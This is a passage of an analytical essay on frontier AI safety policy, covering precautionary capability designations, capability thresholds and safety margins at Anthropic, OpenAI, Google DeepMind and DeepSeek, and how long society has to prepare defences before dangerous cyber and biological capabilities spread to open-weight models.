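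The new classifiers were also narrow. At first they covered only biological weapons, and they targeted long sequences of help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic still expected them to block some legitimate requests. A developer can evidently prepare for a grave danger without restricting every related subject.

### OpenAI's precautionary designations

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and so treats the model as if it has. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. The company said the model might have dangerous biological capabilities and applied extra safeguards. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had said much the same about their own leading models within about three months of the Opus 4 release.

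In February 2026 OpenAI extended the practice to cyberattacks. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first launch it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above. *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level.

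Further work confirmed the precautionary designation of Astra in less than a month. This is only one case, and OpenAI was judging its own model, so it is weak evidence about how often such designations turn out to be right. The dates are better evidence for the lead-time argument. OpenAI's first firm "Critical" finding came only about seven months after its first precautionary "High" designation for cyberattacks. A developer that waited for the "High" designation before starting on safeguards for "Critical" capability would have had about seven months to finish them, which might be enough for a classifier but probably not for a major improvement in the security of the weights.

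### Pachocki's forecast

In *An Alien Mind*, published a few days after the Astra finding, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes how reasoning models became a growing part of the economy and transformed computer security over three years. If development continues on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He calls for "extreme caution" and wants voluntary commitments such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the essay as a call for companies to slow down.

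In its March 2025 safety post, OpenAI linked outsized caution to an outdated belief in one sudden leap. Pachocki's tone is very different, but his position is closer to the post's than his tone suggests. He attributes progress to steadily growing computing power, so his "jumps" may be fast continuous growth. OpenAI also favoured acting early in the 2025 post. The clearer change is in how much danger a senior figure at OpenAI expects, and how soon.

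Outsiders can't easily check his forecast, because he bases it partly on internal results. He also admits that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. That is a reason to prepare for a range of outcomes, including ones milder than he expects.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI, and that there is little time to secure critical systems with the best models available. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon can therefore conclude that developers should slow down or that they should hurry. Pachocki is drawn to both conclusions, but he warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

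### Present safeguards as evidence of readiness

Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, believes that almost all the risk comes from more powerful models that don't exist yet, so it matters fairly little how many attacks current safeguards stop. He studies these safeguards because they show whether companies are honest, open and on track for harder problems. Keeping a government's hackers away from future models, for example, is much harder than keeping extremists away from current ones.

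The record Stein-Perlman found in 2025 worried him. OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their classifiers were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own, and he found xAI's claims about the security of its weights very implausible. Just before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it changed the standard to exclude many insiders from the attackers covered. He presumed that Anthropic could not meet the old version.

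His approach is attractive because it relies less on prediction. Outsiders can check whether a company has delivered the protections it promised for this year's model, but nobody can verify a forecast about a model due in 2028. A company that fails to deliver those protections is unlikely to manage the harder task of safeguarding more capable models. Success is weaker evidence, because a company that builds a good classifier may still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

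Stein-Perlman's view of misuse also limits how far he supports building safeguards early. He considers the misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, partly because he expects everyone to notice that it is serious before it becomes catastrophic. In the worst case, he says, companies could then stop offering the models widely. If he is right, the developer of a hosted model can add safeguards somewhat late and still avoid catastrophe. Theft of the weights concerns him more, because nobody can withdraw a stolen model. Even so, he doesn't think one careful company should adopt the strictest security alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to rush.

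### How much a forecast can justify

Sceptics object that a forecast can justify any level of defence. Suppose a future model might help someone start an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion if the probability is one in a thousand, but only $10 million if it is one in a hundred thousand. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart for a model that doesn't exist, so the case for a $100 million safeguard depends on which one somebody happens to believe.

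Mosca's inequality determines when to start building safeguards, not how much to build. *GAUGE* points out that every deadline implies a forecast, which partly answers sceptics because they can't avoid forecasting by doing nothing. But this only obliges both sides to support their forecasts with evidence, however alarming those forecasts are.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, proposes in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that governments concentrate on abilities that let attackers do what was previously impossible or impractical, such as making a biological weapon without much scientific training. Governments would put controls on those abilities before attackers could exploit them, and leave familiar harms such as deepfakes mostly to existing law. This limit would stop governments from using a vague forecast to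 justify restrictions on everything. Frazier concedes that the line can be hard to draw, and his proposal doesn't settle how strong the controls should be.

The lead-time argument supports only building a safeguard early, not switching it on. Building a classifier costs the developer money, but honest biologists lose nothing until the developer starts blocking their questions. A developer could therefore build safeguards based on a fairly weak forecast, and require better evidence, such as test results from the finished model, before restricting the public. Weight security suits this approach particularly well because most customers would never notice it.

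### When a developer "cannot rule out" danger

A developer that relies on test results may be unable to rule out danger only because its tests are poor. It could then give even a harmless model a precautionary designation and restrict customers' use of it.

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 holds up fairly well against this objection. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 3.7, and it found that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. Its tests could therefore separate some models from others, and its doubts about Opus 4 came from that model's own results. The objection will be stronger if every new model does so well on the stand-in tasks that developers cannot rule out danger for any release, because the phrase would then no longer distinguish one model from another.

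Poor tests can also make a dangerous model look safe. Stein-Perlman argues that developers had not shown that models just below their strongest, including Sonnet 4, lacked dangerous biological abilities. If he is right, Anthropic's tests were worse at telling dangerous models from safe ones than they appeared, but the likely mistake was giving Sonnet 4 too little protection rather than giving Opus 4 too much. Weak tests are therefore a reason to improve the tests, and don't in themselves favour weaker safeguards.

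They are also a reason to make precautionary designations temporary. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them, but gave no date for deciding. A company has little incentive to finish such tests, because nobody will blame it for keeping a safeguard, while removing one that later proves necessary would cause a scandal. Developers could counter this by setting a date by which they will either confirm the danger or publicly justify keeping the restrictions.

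## The case for capability thresholds with a safety margin

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. The developer decides how much protection a model needs by testing what it can do, so it can act before criminals misuse the model and without having to predict what models will be like in 2030.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy based on it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

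Capability thresholds appeal largely because people can support the same promise without first agreeing on forecasts. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be much use to a bioterrorist should expect the promise to impose very little burden, because no model will reach the threshold. Someone who expects such a model next year gets the safeguards by then.

### From threshold to safeguard

The developer first describes the ability that worries it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, still has a threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training obtain chemical or biological weapons. The developer then picks tasks to stand in for that ability and decides which scores would be alarming.

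The developer then tests the model, and it has to try hard to bring out the model's full capabilities, since an attacker would. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public log of changes to its policy that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A developer that skips these techniques may clear a dangerous model because its tests missed what the model can do.

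Next, the developer compares the scores with an alert level set some way below the threshold. If the model scores below the alert level, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. The safety margin is the gap between the alert level and the point where serious harm becomes possible.

Red teams then attack the new safeguards to see whether they hold. The cycle repeats because the next model will be stronger and people keep finding ways to get more out of the current one.

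### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose a developer's best model scores just below the threshold, and the developer tests again M months later. If capability doubles every D months, it grows between the two tests by a factor of:

2^(M/D)

One estimate is that the cyber abilities of leading models double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. A developer that tests every six months therefore needs to set its alert level at about 41% of the threshold, or its models could pass the threshold before the next test. If it tests every three months, it can set the alert level at about 64%.

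These figures don't account for the time the developer needs to switch on stronger safeguards after a bad result, or for the chance that its tests understate what the model can do. Suppose it tests every three months and needs two more months to respond, and its tests could understate capability by a factor of 1.5. Capability can grow by a factor of 2.1 in those five months, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a margin of about 3.1. The alert level should then be about a third of the threshold, and models will reach it nearly eight months before they reach the threshold. During those months, honest users live with restrictions on models that aren't yet dangerous, so the promise may be more of a burden than the sceptic expected.

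Testing every model before its release solves part of the problem, because the developer no longer has to guess what changed between scheduled tests. It doesn't help with models that the developer's staff already use, or with released models that improve when someone gives them better tools.

The formula also assumes that capability can double. The length of the tasks a model can complete can double, but nobody knows whether a model that handles tasks twice as long is twice as useful to an attacker. Growth may not be smooth, either. A margin of two or three wouldn't have covered the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Firefox test. So the if-then approach still needs a forecast, even if only for a few months ahead.

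### The first margins

Anthropic's first policy measured the margin in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed would therefore be tested again, after at most a fourfold increase, before it could become dangerous.

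Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, worked much the same way. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on a finished model. It planned "early warning evaluations" to flag a model before it reached a threshold.

Anthropic found its own rules hard to keep. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushing. It also disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't predict the margin with any confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly.

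Three days hardly matter, and a careful test every six months may well be better than a hurried one every three. But a longer interval between tests needs a wider safety margin, and Anthropic lengthened the interval just as it admitted it couldn't measure its margin. That was probably tolerable for the models of 2024, but it would be much less so if capability more than doubled between tests.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

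The thresholds turned out to be a bigger problem than the test dates. In its February 2026 post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't be sure whether they had passed them.

Biology is its main example. The models knew enough to pass most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, either, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models had come out by the time the trial ended. If a trial takes nine months and capability doubles every 4.7 months, the newest models at the end will be almost four times as capable as the one tested.

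A safety margin is partly meant to make developers strengthen their safeguards before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

The ambiguity was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. It now concedes that its own uncertainty made its case weak. This seems right, and it is a problem for the whole approach. A cautious developer can use a threshold to decide when to take precautions even if the evidence is ambiguous, but such evidence is unlikely to persuade a government that would rather do nothing.

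### What Anthropic dropped

In Version 3.0, Anthropic abandoned a central promise of its earlier policy, which was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now believes that keeping such a promise could make the world less safe, because if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

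Anthropic also stopped trying to define the higher AI Safety Levels. In 2023 it had left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in once it knew more. By 2026, some of the requirements they would have included looked impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND, a research institute, had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers and concluded that nobody could currently meet it. Anthropic could have written definitions that were easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

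The policy now contains two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out one set whatever its competitors do, and recommends the other for the whole industry without promising to follow it alone. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The two sets of measures differ much more for CB-2 than for CB-1.

CB-1 is the threshold at which a model can help people who have basic training make known kinds of weapons. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry, but it won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

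The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have safeguards and weight security that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers. For its own models, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting these threats. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop attackers with fairly modest resources, so Anthropic recommends stronger protection for CB-2 models than it promises for its own.

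Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the same complaint. He argues that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In a companion post, he argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later. He credits the company for announcing the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, advocated the change. He thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers public goals.

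There is some evidence that public goals work. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding attacks on its chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as all the participants in its rewards programme for outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. Meeting the goal also never required the company to hold back a model, which is when a promise matters most because keeping it is expensive.

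### Levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, when someone could already steal or misuse it.

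This second rule affected OpenAI's work in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, until the work met stricter security controls. The magazine also reported that OpenAI was looking to revise the framework.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) explains that each level for misuse describes in words how a model could help people cause severe harm. If a model reaches one, Google DeepMind has to plan how to reduce the risk or suspend deployment until it has dealt with the danger. The company expects the levels to "evolve over time", but its framework gives no details of the analysis behind them.

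A threshold described in words can specify the harm people fear, and a developer can't stay below it merely by training a model to do badly on one test. But two honest people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's difficulty with biology could easily arise at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives safety margins some backing from outside the companies. Developers that sign it must define tiers of risk and leave an appropriate margin below the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in a model after testing, tests that understate its ability, and safeguards that attackers defeat. The calculation above makes much the same allowances, but the Code doesn't quantify them.

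Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, though they can give a range of dates. This requirement addresses a weakness of if-then commitments, because a developer that only tests and reacts may have too little time to prepare the next tier's safeguards. It also lets a regulator question the developer's forecast.

METR (2025) has written a sample framework that a developer might publish, based mainly on the Code. In the sample, a developer compares its test results with its risk tiers before deciding whether to go ahead. Another METR sample includes safety margins "to account for uncertainty in measurements". But METR says it doesn't believe the framework in its November 2025 sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could apparently do roughly what the Code asks and still have too small a safety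 margin.

### DeepSeek's three levels

Margins matter more to developers that publish their weights, since they can't strengthen the safeguards later. In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, set out the conditions under which it might keep a model's weights to itself. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from a Chinese technology news site, describes three levels in the company's summary of its policy on systemic risk:

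- A model is at L1 if it is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights.
- A model is at L2 if it matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must check it against certain red lines, apply strict safeguards and explicitly approve its release. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a release in stages.
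- A model is at L3 if it matches or exceeds the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show an adequate safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model that trails the leaders overall can therefore still face the strictest rules in one area, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out. Approval to offer a model online doesn't cover publishing its weights. If DeepSeek can't show a margin for an L3 model, it can postpone publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

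The policy sensibly requires the most evidence before the one step DeepSeek can never undo. Its main weakness is that the levels depend on what other developers have released. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then be at L1, where the lightest rules apply, even if the same model might have been at L3 a year earlier. If every developer used levels like these, models across the industry could become steadily more dangerous without any of them reaching a higher level.

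The red lines could prevent this, because they don't move when a rival releases something. But DeepSeek has to check only models at L2 and above against them. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company as saying it bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. DeepSeek will revise its limits as expert opinion and international agreements develop, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

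DeepSeek also documents its safety margin internally, so outsiders may not be able to check it. Still, any published rule is an improvement. The Bulgarian report cites an analysis in which only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results.

### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by what a model can do, but both let a competitor's behaviour affect the safeguards that follow. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

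Anthropic has a procedure for arguing that its models add little to a risk that other companies' models already pose. If the company relies partly on this argument to go ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

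However, Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building AI that can automate AI research. It will continue the delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but may stop sooner if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

The harm a developer does by relaxing its safeguards depends on how easily attackers can switch to another model. In a hypothetical example, a careful developer's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a rival's stop 60%. Of 100 attackers, 70 use the rival's model and 28 succeed, while 30 use the careful developer's model and one or two succeed. If the careful developer relaxed its safeguards to the rival's level, about 40 attackers would succeed instead of about 30, an increase of roughly a third. If 95 attackers had already been using the rival's model, the increase would be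 only about 5%.

The argument for following competitors is therefore strongest when attackers can easily switch to another model. METR's August 2025 sample framework requires developers to protect a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as the available open-weight models. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one anybody can download. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is hosted, since the rival might soon improve its safeguards or cut attackers off.

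It is also hard to apply honestly. A developer has to judge whether a rival's model is equally dangerous and whether the rival's safeguards are worse, usually from outside the company and with a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information about its competitors. Two developers could also each use the other to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to remain the more protective company limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but they could still end up only slightly better than bad ones. Public notice and board approval make it harder for a company to relax its safeguards quietly, but they don't remove these problems.

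### Thresholds that move as models approach

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone. Some of the changes were clarifications, but others concerned the thresholds themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revised CB-2 and a new threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

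It is hard to say whether CB-2 has become easier or harder to reach. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state programme's weapons development. The July 2026 text instead describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team is much smaller than a state programme, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now replace a top specialist, which requires much more than giving substantial help. A model could plausibly reach either threshold without reaching the other.

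Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic wrote its first ones when language models were little more than chat programs, and it would be foolish to keep a definition that no longer identifies the danger. But a developer learns most about a threshold's faults when a model comes close to it, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from moving it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard just before having to meet it. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the change shows that such revisions can look self-serving to outsiders, even if the company had a decent reason.

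Even a threshold that later moves can get safeguards built. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3. Those classifiers still exist, whatever has happened to the policy since. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. This is the company's own account, but it fits the work Anthropic did before releasing Opus 4.

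A movable threshold is much less useful for stopping a developer that badly wants to go ahead. Anthropic must publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it could in principle change a threshold and release a model under the new one on the same day. The board must approve the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether the thresholds are good ones.

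A few rules would make revisions easier to trust. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately but wait several months before loosening one. For a year after any change, it could report how its current models measure against both the old and new definitions, so that outsiders could see whether the change had exempted a particular model. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their models, and whether that case is good enough. Third parties would also be better placed than the developer to decide when a threshold needs to change.

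## The case for preparing society before a capability spreads

A capability threshold constrains only the developer that adopts it. Another company can reach the same capability a few months later and publish the weights, after which the first company's classifiers hardly matter. Some writers conclude that safeguards on a model only delay misuse. They want governments and companies to build society's defences against what the best models can do now, because they expect criminals to have equally capable models soon.

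Preparing society before a capability spreads takes less forecasting than building safeguards for models that don't exist yet. If a restricted model can already break into a certain kind of software, defenders know such a model is possible and only have to estimate when attackers will get one.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sets out the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes the frontier, which is whatever the best model can do at a given time, from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more and more. The first model to reach a fixed capability may also be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly as chips and training methods improve.

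*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3 to show how quickly training costs can fall. The computing needed to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Jack Clark's rough figures for GPT-2 imply a similar rate of decline, about eightfold every two years. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls tenfold every two years, an equivalent will cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. A government could probably monitor everyone able to spend $100 million on a model, but not everyone able to spend $1 million.

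A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one, so preventing misuse means restricting access to a fixed level of capability. Toner argues that a permanent restriction would have to become increasingly intrusive even as it became less effective. She compares it to a world in which bomb-makers need less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

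### The nonproliferation case

Toner was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists in much the same way as they restrict the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. They think the threat of sabotage can restrain rival states. For terrorists and small pariah states, they propose controlling access to the capability itself, in three ways:

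- Governments would keep track of advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to these groups.
- Developers, with governments' support, would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- AI companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious users, much as DNA sellers can screen their orders.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all countries, even competitors, have an interest in controlling scarce inputs. Such controls have to work in only a few places, while a defence has to work everywhere an attacker might strike. That is a large advantage if one missed attack could kill millions of people. But Hendrycks and colleagues class coordination between countries and the threat from insiders as "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution.

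Toner accepts that such attacks could be catastrophic and that society isn't ready for them. She is open to all three measures and objects mainly to the goal of containing a capability indefinitely. When she presses other supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which she also supports.

Falling costs support Toner's argument over a decade, but they matter less over the next year or two because very few organisations can train a model close to the frontier. The leading open-weight models come from a handful of companies, including the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For now, a capability spreads when one of these companies publishes a model's weights, long before a hobbyist could train anything similar. The companies could delay that spread by holding back their most dangerous models, as DeepSeek's policy allows, and nobody would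 have to inspect home computers.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability in frontier AI models and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay a capability's spread, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Researchers can also forecast the capability more clearly, so that preparation starts sooner. She thinks uplift trials help with this, because a developer can use the results to warn everyone else.

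Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and water systems about the attacks they are likely to face, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic. She notes that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as sketches.

Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures into three kinds, which they apply to a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure:

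- Avoidance makes the attack harder or more costly to attempt. Countries could agree to cooperate in tracking and prosecuting cyberterrorists.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. Operators could use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems.
- Remedy limits the damage from an attack that succeeds. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients when the grid goes down.

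These match the three terms in the formula for expected harm. Their main advantage over a classifier, which protects only the model it is attached to, is that none depends on which model the attacker used or whether it had safeguards.

The main weakness of measures to prepare society is that they need action from thousands of organisations, many of which have never thought about AI. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

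### How long the buffer lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

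Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. But a secret model gives outside defenders no extra time to prepare, because they don't know what is coming.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched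 Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it tested only a small number of networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

Attackers can also save money by waiting. On tasks that both models always completed, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro.

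AISI warned that it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would also catch up with Claude Mythos Preview's recent jump in capability. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, soon provided some evidence. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

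That was only one test, run by a competitor of Z.ai. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines many cyber tests and found a longer lag of six to seven months. Together, the two results suggest a buffer of roughly five to seven months for cyberattacks, which is close to AISI's range.

A lag of a few months can still leave defenders with much better models than attackers have. In CAISI's evaluation, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Defenders who can use those models should be able to find some flaws that attackers' models will miss.

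### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in some widely used software on the first day of the buffer. The software's maker needs time to write a fix, and the owners of the affected machines then have to install it. If half of the remaining unprotected machines get the fix every H months, the share still exposed when attackers get a similar model is:

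2^(−(B − F)/H)

Here B is the length of the buffer and F is the time needed to write the fix, both in months. In a hypothetical case, the fix takes one month and H is two months, because many machines update themselves while hospitals and factories test each update first. A four-month buffer leaves 35% of the machines exposed at the end, and a seven-month buffer leaves 12.5%. The three extra months cut the number of exposed machines by nearly two thirds, so even a modest delay can be worthwhile.

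Defenders have less time to get fixes installed for flaws they find later. If the model finds one at the end of the third month of a four-month buffer, the fix comes out just as attackers catch up, and every machine is still exposed because none has installed it.

Fixes can also help attackers, because the change in the code may reveal the flaw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before it sends them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this interval. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. So besides repairing a large backlog of flaws during the buffer, software makers have to get every later fix to users much faster, since attackers will keep this ability after the buffer ends.

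Biological defences can take longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine from a large trial that December. Those 11 months were exceptionally fast, but still longer than a seven-month buffer. Nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in advance, so Toner emphasises measures that would help in almost any outbreak, such as antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly scale up production, and better disease monitoring. A government might manage to stock up on masks within seven months, but it would be unlikely to get a new antiviral that quickly.

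AISI's figures cover only cyberattacks, so the buffer for biology could be longer or shorter, and it may have ended for some tasks. In 2025, Toner thought society had already entered the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models lag behind closed models in biology by about as much as they do on Epoch AI's general index, people could probably download comparable models by the middle of 2026.

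### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic tried to use the time before a capability spreads when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company instead launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model for defence.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides some outside support for a real effect, describing a spike in published software flaws after the announcement.

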